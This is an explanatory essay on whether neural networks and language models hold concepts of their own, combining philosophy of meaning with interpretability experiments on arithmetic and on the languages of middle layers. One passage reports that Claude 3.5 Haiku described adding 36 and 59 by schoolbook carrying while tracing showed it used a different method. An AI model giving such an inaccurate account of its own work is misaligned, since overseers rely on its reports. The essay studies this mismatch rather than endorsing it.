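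Integration means adopting the foreign content. People could introduce a word, "gloobish", that means "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light ...". This is easy, but it teaches them nothing about the feature. It would be better if "gloobish" came to mean the feature itself, as "elm" means elm even when the speaker can't tell an elm from a beech. Speakers can use "elm" this way because they defer to people who can tell the trees apart. Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether anyone can defer to an AI system in the same way, since it may not know anything.

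The issue matters in practice. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being, but nobody can give that rule to a system that has no concept of injury. People would first have to find a concept in the system that was suitably related to human harm. Cappelen and Dever are fairly hopeful about such work. They call AI systems "fundamentally different, but not alien", because people build them for human purposes and train them to make distinctions that people care about.

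### A world inside the model

M. Beatrice Fazi, a philosopher of computation, argued in 2024 that a language model builds a world of its own. The media theorist Shane Denson drew on Davidson to argue against her in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* (2025), and she replied in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*.

Fazi starts from the fact that a language model has no direct access to the things its words refer to. It has only the relations between words, which training turns into relations between vectors. She thinks the model unifies these into a coherent whole, a process she calls "synthesis", borrowing Immanuel Kant's term. The result is "a world" within the model rather than "the world" outside it. She does not say the process copies human thinking, and she leaves open whether models understand anything.

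Denson accepts that models produce real language by some kind of synthesis, but he thinks the separate world is another conceptual scheme of the sort Davidson ruled out. People who say that a model has hallucinated, or produced a plausible falsehood, assume that most of its output is about the same objects as their own speech. Otherwise they could not pick out the mistakes. Denson thinks the training text connects the model to those objects. The people who wrote it had senses and lived among the things they described, so the model in effect uses human beings as its sense organs. Fazi says that a model can connect "sea" with the Italian "mare" but not with childhood summers by the Mediterranean. Denson replies that a model trained on enough writing from the region might make that association about as well as most people who speak both languages.

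He also argues that there is no translation between the vectors themselves and words, just as there is none between a brain's electrical activity and its owner's words. He concludes that translation hasn't failed here, because it was never possible, and so the vectors give us little reason to speak of a second scheme. This argument may show that activations are not a language, but a map is not a language either, and it can still mark regions we have no names for.

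Fazi answers that hallucinations are errors only from our point of view. The model produces false sentences the same way it produces true ones, by continuing text according to learned probabilities. She says people and machines exchange tokens but not necessarily their meaning. She compares this to meeting visitors from another planet, who would still come from their own world even if we built a common space with them. She therefore counts three worlds: the machine's, ours and a shared one. She denies that this is relativism. Kuhn later described incommensurability as local, affecting groups of related terms, and Fazi thinks different ways of thinking can be compared even without a common measure. Like Feyerabend, she rejects Davidson's assumption that to interpret is to translate.

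Fazi is right about how false sentences arise, but she also says that a model's outputs are true, from its own perspective, as long as they fit its internal representations. That makes error almost impossible, and a state that can't be wrong doesn't represent anything. In the Othello-playing network, by contrast, the internal state for a square can represent the disc as black when it is white. That state is wrong about the board, however well it fits the rest of the network.

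Denson's argument is more convincing about what a model's outputs refer to than about the concepts behind them. Chinese and Greek astronomers grouped the same stars into different constellations. Similarly, a model could always refer to our world and still sort it differently than we do. Denson would then be right that there is a single world, and much of the strangeness Fazi wants to explain would remain.

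### Do a model's words mean anything?

Denson and Fazi take the outputs of language models to be real language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny this. If they are right, a model's sentences express no concepts, human or otherwise.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models have none of the right kind. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say Sita has said something false, even though her listeners would naturally choose the other reading, which would make her sentence true. So her intention settled which sense of "bat" she used. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend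 this to all words, because marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves and the speaker has to pick out one set of conventions among many. The intention need not be conscious. It is enough that Sita has the concept of the animal and that this concept explains why she says "bat".

They think models fail even this modest test because tokens often don't match words, training rewards only the prediction of tokens, and a model uses the same vector for "bat" whether it means the animal or the cricket bat. The claim about vectors is true only of the table where the model first looks up its tokens. After attention, the vector for "bat" differs between a text that has already mentioned a cave and one that has mentioned cricket. A model can therefore have different states for the two meanings, and these can explain what it writes next, though this doesn't prove that the model has intentions.

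Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, accept that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions but deny that words need such intentions to be meaningful. In one of their examples, a doctor wants a nurse to give Mary her medicine at six o'clock. He doesn't know that his watch stopped at four, an hour ago, or that Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. He points at the room and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." The nurse gives the medicine to Jane at seven and can fairly claim to have followed his instructions. The doctor's words had a public meaning that differed from what he had in mind.

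The doctor's case seems to support the opposite conclusion from Sita's. In Sita's case, we interpret "bat" as the speaker intended, despite the obvious public reading. In the doctor's, we give "she" and "in two hours" their public reading, even though the speaker intended something else. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still reply that the doctor meant to speak English to somebody. The example shows that meaning can differ from intention, but it would take a further argument to show that there can be meaning without any intention behind it.

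Stone and Stojnić also argue that critics of chatbots must assume that the output means something in order to criticise it. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It replied that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. Calling the reply false treats it as a claim about her essays. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's idea of ersatz meaning offers an answer. If an ant leaves a trail in the sand that looks like an English sentence, we can read it as one, but only by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They think we do the same with chatbots' output, and often learn something from it.

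The ant is a poor comparison in that its trail resembles English by accident, whereas a model's output resembles English because millions of people wrote English with particular meanings. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen build on this connection with the example of Lucy, who knows nothing about the mathematician Peano except a false statement on a website. When she repeats it, she is still talking about Peano, because she picked up his name from people who used it for him. They suggest that a model could pick up names in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy implicitly defers to other speakers and a model doesn't. Steffen Koch reaches a similar conclusion to Mandelkern and Linzen's using a causal theory of names, a strategy that *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025) calls needlessly controversial.

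Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a model to a photocopier, which has no intentions but produces meaningful pages. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that if the writers of the training data had spoken a language with the same sentences as English but quite different meanings, the model would have come out exactly the same. They conclude that its outputs do not depend on meaning. But the photocopier would also have produced the same pages, and they accept that its copies mean something. The difference is that a photocopier reproduces text unchanged, while a model recombines it. People can reasonably disagree about how much recombination meaning can survive.

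This dispute has less bearing than it seems to on whether a machine has concepts of its own. Stone and Stojnić say they are discussing the language a chatbot produces, not whether the chatbot itself means anything by it. If English conventions give its sentences their meaning, that meaning doesn't depend on what happens inside the model, so fluent English would be weak evidence that the model's concepts are ours. And if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about the sentences, a state inside the model might still represent something in the sense used here, since that depends on what the model uses the state for.

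### Sharing concepts through text alone

Even if a chatbot's words have their ordinary meanings, one may doubt that it could have the concept of a headache, or of skin, when it has met these things only in writing. Social externalism, which Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge developed in the 1970s, eases this doubt. Burge imagines a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, and when his doctor says so, he accepts the correction. He had a false belief about arthritis, so he must have had the concept of arthritis, although he didn't fully understand it. What his concept covered depended partly on how other people used the word.

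On this view a concept differs from a conception, which is everything a person associates with the concept. The doctor and the patient share the concept of arthritis but have very different conceptions of it. A medical chatbot might have the concept of a headache with an odd conception of it, full of textbook facts but without any memory of pain, provided it adjusted its use of the word when people who knew better corrected it. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, learned English and wrote books in it, and few people would say that she didn't understand the word "red". But she had a body and the sense of touch, so her case only partly supports the chatbot's.

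A defender of this view could still deny that a model that only predicts text has human concepts. What a state stands for depends on the system's job, and such a model's job is to predict words correctly. The state it uses to continue "My skin is" might therefore stand for the word "skin". A chatbot whose job is to advise patients is different, because its advice will be good only if it is right about their skin.

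The distinction is less clear in practice. Othello-GPT was trained only to continue lists of moves, yet it tracked the board, presumably because the position determines which moves can come next. Similarly, a model may predict what people write about rashes better if it keeps track of the rashes themselves. Most chatbots have also had further training that rewards useful answers.

Social externalism supports the idea that machines have human concepts, but it doesn't imply that they have no others. It also applies only to concepts that go with a public word. If a state in a middle layer matches no word, no community of speakers can fix its content through usage, so researchers have to work out that content from how the model uses the state.

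### When is a format a language?

Davidson compares languages, but a network's activations could represent things without being a language. For example, a photograph can represent a face even though no part of it works as a noun or a verb.

Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that people think in an inner language distinct from English. A child who learns a word, he reasoned, has to form and test hypotheses about what it means, and she needs something to form them in. In 1988 he and Zenon Pylyshyn added an argument from systematicity. Anyone who can think that Ann helps Bo can also think that Bo helps Ann. An inner language would explain this, because the parts of its sentences can change places. Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that neural networks do not explain it unless they implement such a language.

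A small example shows the difficulty. Let Ann be (1, 0) and Bo be (0, 1). If a network simply adds the two vectors, it gets (1, 1) for both thoughts and loses track of who helps whom. Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying each name by a vector for its role before adding. With (1, 0) for the helper and (0, 1) for the person helped, the two thoughts become:

$$\text{Ann helps Bo}:\ \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

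$$\text{Bo helps Ann}:\ \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The results now differ, and multiplying either one by the helper's role vector gives back the helper's name. Written out in a row, each is just a list of four numbers. So a vector can have the structure of a sentence, but researchers have to test whether the vectors in a trained network do.

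In *The Best Game in Town* (2023), Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum list six properties of a language of thought. The tests beside them are suggested ways to look for each property in a network.

| Property | Meaning | Test for a network |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | A representation has separate parts | Change "red" to "green" in its state for "red cup" and check that it still represents a cup |
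| Role-filler independence | A part stays the same whatever role it plays | Find Ann's vector when she is the helper and check that it also works when she is helped |
| Predicate–argument structure | Properties and relations apply to individuals | Swap the states that link "chipped" to one cup and "clean" to another, and ask which cup is chipped |
| Logical operators | There are parts for "not", "and", "or" and "if" | Copy the state for "not" into an unrelated statement and see whether the answer reverses |
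| Inferential promiscuity | One representation can serve in many inferences | Change the state for "the shop is shut" and ask several questions that depend on it |
| Abstract content | The content isn't tied to one sense or kind of input | See whether one state serves for the word "dog", a photograph of a dog and a recorded bark |

They treat the six as a cluster that tends to occur together, so a system can be more or less language-like, and failing one test wouldn't settle the matter.

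A network that passed all six tests would have a language of its own in a fairly strict sense, since its inner sentences would not be English, but every concept in that language might still be one of ours. The map-making AI would probably fail most of the tests and yet have content that nobody shares. The network's inner language would not be private in the sense that Wittgenstein attacked, where only the user could know what the words mean, because researchers can examine and change its internal states.

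### Four degrees of difference

"A scheme of its own" can mean at least four things, each more demanding than the one before: a different format, different boundaries between categories, content that people lack but could learn, and content that they could not learn. Suppose a dairy trains a network on sensor readings and milk records to predict which of its cheeses will crack as they age. The cheesemakers call a cheese ripe from its sixtieth day.

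Researchers find a direction in the network's activations that separates cheeses under 60 days old from the rest. When they shift the activations for a young cheese along that direction, the network treats the cheese as an old one. The network has the cheesemakers' category in a different format, and any network that has learned a human category will show this difference in format.

Suppose the switch comes at 50 days for cheeses made from summer milk and at 64 days for those made from winter milk. The network and the cheesemakers would then classify a 55-day-old summer cheese differently. Their boundaries differ, but the cheesemakers can still state the network's rule in a sentence.

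As with the ketch and the yawl, one could say either that the network has a different concept of ripeness or that it has the usual concept and is wrong about some cheeses. Its training helps to decide which. If it learned from labels that the cheesemakers wrote, its answer about the summer cheese is a mistake. If it learned only from which cheeses cracked, its training never taught it to match the cheesemakers' use of "ripe", and there is little reason to call the difference a mistake.

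Suppose next that the network relies on a state that no available description captures. The best rule the cheesemakers can state in their own vocabulary agrees with the network on 70 per cent of cheeses, where guessing would give 50. The state also helps the network predict mould, a task it took on later, so its use isn't limited to one problem. After researchers show the staff 400 cheeses that the network has sorted, the staff agree with it on 93 per cent of new ones and begin using the distinction to decide which cheeses to move. That would be alien content that people could learn, and it would become part of the staff's scheme too once they had a word for it. Something similar may have happened with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess.

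The hardest case to establish is the one in which the staff never do better than 50 per cent, while the state keeps predicting cracks in new cheeses. Their failure might only mean that the lessons were bad, or that the sensors detect a difference that people can't. Or the network's rule might be a list of 4,000 conditions that are each easy to understand but too numerous to keep in mind at once. English could still express such a list, and a patient person could apply it with a printed table.

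To show more than this, the researchers would have to rule out every description, however long, and no number of failed lessons can do that. Content that no description could convey to the staff may still exist, as Nagel's nine-year-olds remind us. But even if the network had such content, the staff would know that the state picks out some property of cheeses that makes them crack. They would lack one concept in a subject where they and the network otherwise deal with the same milk, shelves and days.

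## Experiments on arithmetic: how networks represent the numbers they calculate with

Researchers can compare a network's concepts with a person's more easily in arithmetic than in most subjects, where it is hard to say exactly which concept a person would use. There is one right answer to 36 + 59, people know several ways of reaching it, and researchers can calculate in advance what a network's activations should look like if it used each method.

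### Adding by going round a circle

The best-understood case is a small network that does addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 51 comes after 50. It quickly memorised the sums it was given, but it took about 10,000 passes through them to get nearly all the others right.

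By then the network was turning each number into a point on each of several circles. On a circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* is *ka*/113 of a turn from the starting point. The network learned five main frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

For example, 50 + 80 is 130, or 17 modulo 113. On the circle with frequency 14, 50 is at 70.1 degrees (after six full turns) and 80 is at 328.1 degrees. The two angles add up to 398.2 degrees, or 38.2 after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle for 17.

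The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores their cosines and sines, which are the two coordinates of a point on the circle, and adding those would not add the angles. A standard identity from trigonometry does the job. With *w* = 2π × 14/113,

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$0.341 \times 0.849 - 0.940 \times (-0.528) \approx 0.786$$

This is the cosine of 38.2 degrees. A similar identity gives the sine, 0.619.

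The network then scores every possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 for the right answer and less for any other. A single circle would be enough if the arithmetic were perfect, but the margin is tiny, because 25 scores 0.998 on this one. The network therefore adds up the scores from all five circles. If we give the circles equal weight, the scores for 17 and three wrong answers are:

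| Frequency | 17 | 18 | 25 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total (before rounding) | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The correct answer, 17, scores much higher than any wrong answer. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1, which tie. The number next to 17 scores very low, which would be odd if the network stored numbers along a line.

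Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output scores greatly increased its error, while removing everything else reduced it by 70 per cent. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the feed-forward part with formulas made of sines and cosines, which raised the error by 3 per cent and didn't change the accuracy.

Other kinds of network learn much the same procedure. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports it in a recurrent network. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) found similar procedures in transformers whose weights can take only two or three values, so the method doesn't depend on finely graded weights.

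### Clock or pizza?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the procedure above the Clock and describe another way a network can use the circles. In this second procedure, the Pizza, the network finds the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles.

A network can add two numbers on a clock face, where 10 plus 3 is 1, by working out which line through the centre their midpoint is on. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction halfway between 12 and 1, and so does the midpoint between 11 and 2. The midpoint between 4 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, on the same line. All three pairs add up to 1, and each of the other answers has its own line. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, though the answers are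 8 and 10.

Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59, where no two numbers lie exactly opposite each other on a circle but some come close. In one network, they fixed the attention so that it couldn't vary with the input. When they kept one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. The network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, because different circles fail on different pairs. A network with ordinary attention behaved like the Clock.

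Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two procedures. They downloaded a trained Clock network and a trained Pizza network from the earlier study and found the same disc of midpoints in both. They think the Clock as described is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. If they are right, the networks reach cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) by a less direct route than the identity suggests. Both sides still accept that the networks represent numbers as points on circles, which *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

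### Numbers on a helix

Unlike these networks, which were trained only on sums, language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) looked for circles in how three of them represent numbers. Across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98 per cent.

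The models' states for a number *a* fitted a combination of one straight line and four circles, which the paper calls a generalised helix:

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The number 36 sits six tenths of the way round the circle with period 10, in the same place as 46 and 86, so this circle gives the last digit. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers. The line and the circle with period 100 give a number's approximate size.

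To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum, replaced its state for the first number with the state from another sum, and measured how much this raised the score for the other sum's answer. The complete state raised it by 8.34 points at the most effective layer. The nine helix values raised it by 7.21, more than a general-purpose statistical summary of the same size (6.13) and far more than a polynomial (3.09). But when the task was multiplying a number by 1.5, the helix did worse than the summary, so the states probably contain structure that the helix leaves out.

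In GPT-J, attention copies the helices for both numbers to the last position, and the feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum. Later layers convert that helix into a token. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the feed-forward parts combine the helices using the same trigonometric identities as the small network, but they couldn't isolate that computation.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 into February. The model also represents the months on a circle of twelve and could have gone halfway round it, so finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model calculates with it. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's state from the month question into an ordinary addition problem, the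 model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Copying the state for 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to produce "February".

The same 28 neurons in one layer add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Some of the model's mistakes about months come later, when it converts the sum into a month. When it wrongly answered questions such as what month comes twenty months after October (10 + 20 = 30), the copied state still gave the correct sum in 63 per cent of trials.

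### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features that are easier to interpret than its neurons, and mapped which features influenced which. They then tested the resulting hypotheses on other examples by changing features in the original model.

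The model calculated 36 + 59 along two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer, combining something near 36 with something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other found the last digit from a memorised table, in which 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. This resembles the helix, where some parts give a number's size and others its last digit.

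The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in school. When the researchers traced the sum again in this longer conversation, they found the same two paths. The model did add 6 and 9, as it said, but the tracing showed that it made a rough estimate instead of carrying the 1.

Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do them through a separate process of adjusting its weights. So the false explanation needn't be a lie. A single mismatch also doesn't show that models can never report their internal states, which introspection experiments test more directly. But the mismatch does count against the idea that a model frames each step in human words and then turns the words into numbers, because Claude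 had the words for one method and used another.

The feature for "6 + 9" also counts as a concept by the definition used here, because the model reuses it in very different settings. It was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement lasting 38 or 39 minutes began at minute 6 and so should end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

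They report that their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they publish are ones where it worked. The two paths are therefore good evidence of how this model does this sum, but weaker evidence of how language models add in general.

Language models also depart from the schoolbook method on longer sums. A person starts from the right and carries whole numbers to the left, but a language model usually writes the leftmost digit first, so it needs the carry before it has written the digits that produce it. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers and concluded that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity.

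Wen and colleagues give the example 123 + 392 + 136. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and the rest adds up to 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, or 1.51 hundreds. The schoolbook carry is 1. According to the researchers, the model's state reflects the 1.51, which the model then rounds down. If the true value were 1.98 and a little noise turned it into 2.01, the model would carry 2 and the digit would be one too high. The model's errors do cluster near such thresholds. The evidence for the continuous carry comes mostly from maps and probes of the activations, so it is less direct than the evidence from the swaps in Claude. The researchers also recovered some of the lost accuracy by checking the decoded carry against the decoded column sum.

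### Do different models represent numbers alike?

Different language models represent numbers alike in many respects. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the initial vectors for numbers in eight models from three families. The 63 strongest frequencies in these vectors were the same in all eight models, and the similarities between numbers matched much better across models than the similarities between randomly chosen words.

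Some of this agreement reflects how people write numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language-trained model it examined, and also in a simple count of how often each number appears in text, presumably because people favour round numbers. An LSTM, an older kind of network, showed the periods strongly, but a linear probe trying to read the last digit from its vectors scored about 0, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The score for a transformer trained on the same text was 85.

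Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition, with the numbers written in different bases. In base 10, probes could recover remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, they could recover remainders for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the periods were arbitrary and the probes failed. The periods in language models therefore result partly from our counting in tens, whereas the frequencies in the modulo-113 network are unrelated to ten.

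A single model may also represent the same number in more than one way. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 4 12B sums either as text or as pictures of text. For each, they found 22 directions along which swapping the model's internal state usually swaps the answer. The directions for text and pictures differed, and using one set in place of the other gave only 53.2 per cent of the effect on average. This rose to 91.4 per cent after a rotation and a change of scale. So the model keeps the same relations between numbers for both, but in different coordinates.

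Thirteen of the 22 directions have almost no influence on the digit the model is about to write. Juan and colleagues took pairs of numbers with the same first digit and swapped only the part of the state along these 13 directions. The model still wrote the first digit correctly, but in 77.6 per cent of cases its next digit came from the other number. The model therefore represented the whole number before writing it, which is hard to explain if the state represents only the next token.

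The helix fits Gemma less well than older models. In Gemma, the directions closest to simple circles produced 23 per cent of the full effect, compared with 84 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B.

### A new procedure in familiar terms

These experiments are good evidence that networks calculate in their own way. The modulo-113 network adds using circles and trigonometry that nobody gave it, and none of the values it computes on those circles for 50 + 80 is 50, 80 or the answer, 17. Claude's training data must have contained many descriptions of carrying the one, but Claude used a different method in the sum that researchers traced.

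There is also good evidence that people can translate what these networks do into human concepts. A formula from school trigonometry predicts the small network's states well enough to replace most of its neurons. The translation has gaps for language models, such as the step that builds the helix for a sum and much of Gemma's number state, but researchers can still use it to change a model's answer and predict the new one.

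These conclusions are compatible because one is about where a procedure came from and what format it uses, and the other is about whether people can describe it. For example, a child may work out 36 + 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1 without having been shown how, and her teacher can still write the method on the board.

Being able to describe a network's method in human terms does not show that the network learned it from people. The modulo-113 network was not trained on text. It probably arrived at rotation because adding modulo 113 has the same structure as turning a wheel with 113 positions, which mathematicians had also noticed. The language models' periods of 2, 5 and 10, by contrast, do depend on a human convention, writing numbers in base 10.

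These results give little support to the stronger claim that networks have concepts people lack. Remainders, last digits and rough sizes are familiar. The continuous carry comes closest to a concept that schools don't teach, but it is only the total of the columns to the right, divided by the value of the current column.

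## Reading the middle layers: English, a shared code, or neither?

A model that answers a French question in French could use some other format in the layers between. Its internal states there might stand for English words, since English dominates the training text of most large models. They might belong to a code shared by all languages, or they might match no words at all. Sums are a poor way to distinguish these possibilities because 95 looks the same in French and English, so researchers have used opposites, translations and facts about countries instead.

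### The logit lens

After its last layer, a transformer compares the running vector with a vector for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score. With the logit lens, a researcher makes the same comparison using the running vector from a middle layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This can work because each layer only adds to the running vector, so much of what it contains halfway through is still there at the end.

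In 2024, Chris Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 2, a family of models that Meta had trained mostly on English text. Their paper, *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used prompts with one correct next word, such as a request for the Chinese equivalent of a French word. In the early layers, the lens showed that neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent was likely. In the middle layers, the English word became likely, though the task didn't call for English. In the last layers, the Chinese word replaced it.

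Wendler and colleagues preferred to say that Llama 2's middle states represent concepts that lie closer to English tokens than to others. One could also conclude that the model thinks in English and then translates, and the lens can't easily separate the two interpretations. Suppose a state that stands for flowers in general scores 9 with "flower", 6 with the Chinese 花, and far lower with every other token. Softmax turns the first two scores into probabilities of 95 per cent and 5 per cent. The readout looks almost purely English, though the state also aligns strongly with the Chinese word.

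Lisa Schut, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar, in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), looked at whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. The models tended to pass through English-like states for words that carry much of the meaning, and less so for grammatical words. They also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the running vector to change what the model writes. Directions computed from English text worked better than those computed from text in the language the model was writing. So English affected how the models worked, not only how their states looked through the lens.

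In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues emphasize what the languages share. They found that inputs with the same meaning have similar states in the middle layers across languages, and that this extends to arithmetic, computer code, images and sound. The logit lens decodes these shared states into the model's dominant training language. When the researchers intervened on the states using one kind of data, the output for another kind changed predictably. Since a photograph and a Chinese sentence can produce similar states, such a state is hardly an English word, even if its nearest label is one.

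Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used many of the same features for "small" and "opposite" in all three languages, plus separate features for the language of the prompt. Replacing the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym" changed the answer to a synonym in each language, and replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" gave the word for "cold". The model could combine an operation, the concept it applies to and an output language, much as a language of thought would. But the shared features fed more directly into English output words than into French or Chinese ones, which gave English an advantage.

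### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. This assumption fails in earlier layers, where the readout often consists of meaningless fragments. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) replaced the assumption with a measurement in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, working mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

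Their method starts with a tiny change to one number in the running vector at layer ℓ. The change passes through the remaining layers and slightly alters the final vector, both at the same position in the text and at later positions. A Jacobian is the table of all these effects, with one column for each number changed and one row for each number affected. The researchers averaged such tables over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

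$$J_\ell = \text{average of}\ \frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}\ \text{over all prompts and all positions with}\ t' \ge t$$

Here *t* is the position where the change starts, *t*′ is the same or a later position where its effect shows up, and *L* is the last layer. The result is one table per layer. To read an activation, one multiplies it by this table, rescales it and compares it with the token vectors, which make up the table *W*:

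$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If *J* is the table that leaves every vector as it is, this is the logit lens.

A made-up model with two numbers per state shows the difference. Let the output vector for "big" be (1, 0) and the one for "red" (0, 1), and let the state in a middle layer be (0, 3). The logit lens gives "big" a score of 0 and "red" a score of 3. Now suppose that the Jacobians for two prompts, and their average, are

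$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1.2\\ 0.2 & 0\end{pmatrix},\quad \begin{pmatrix}0.2 & 0.6\\ 0.2 & 0.2\end{pmatrix},\quad J=\begin{pmatrix}0.1 & 0.9\\ 0.2 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the state by *J* gives (2.7, 0.3), so the Jacobian lens outputs "big" (ignoring the rescaling). The later layers would have moved the state towards "big", which the logit lens did not show.

Averaging over a thousand unrelated prompts separates what a state generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one context. In a question about legs, for example, a state for "spider" pushes the model towards "8". That effect should mostly disappear in the average, leaving the tendency to say "spider" at some point.

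Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt that require the model to work out an intermediate step stated in neither the question nor the answer. The Jacobian lens found this step more often than the logit lens on all six. One question required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in lower ones. The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer, showed "red" from early on and mostly skipped "Mars", so it recorded the steps poorly even though it predicted the answer well.

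### An English word, or a concept with an English label?

Gurnee and colleagues also asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The middle layers showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer, 大. The lens also showed the word "Chinese". When the researchers replaced the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered 长, which means "long". They conclude that the model in some sense "thinks in English" here and separately represents the language it has to answer in.

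The swap shows that the model uses a direction linked to an English word to produce a Chinese answer, but not that the direction stands for the English word. Other results in the same paper suggest that such a direction often stands for something broader. One feature had "limits", "Limit" and "lím" among its top words, and was active in phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model wasn't about to write any of them. Another responded to "water", "água", "eau" and the beginning of the Russian word for water, and to common French words such as "avec". Its output was the beginning of "eau". That feature combines a concept with a language to produce a word, which would be strange if the concept were already an English word.

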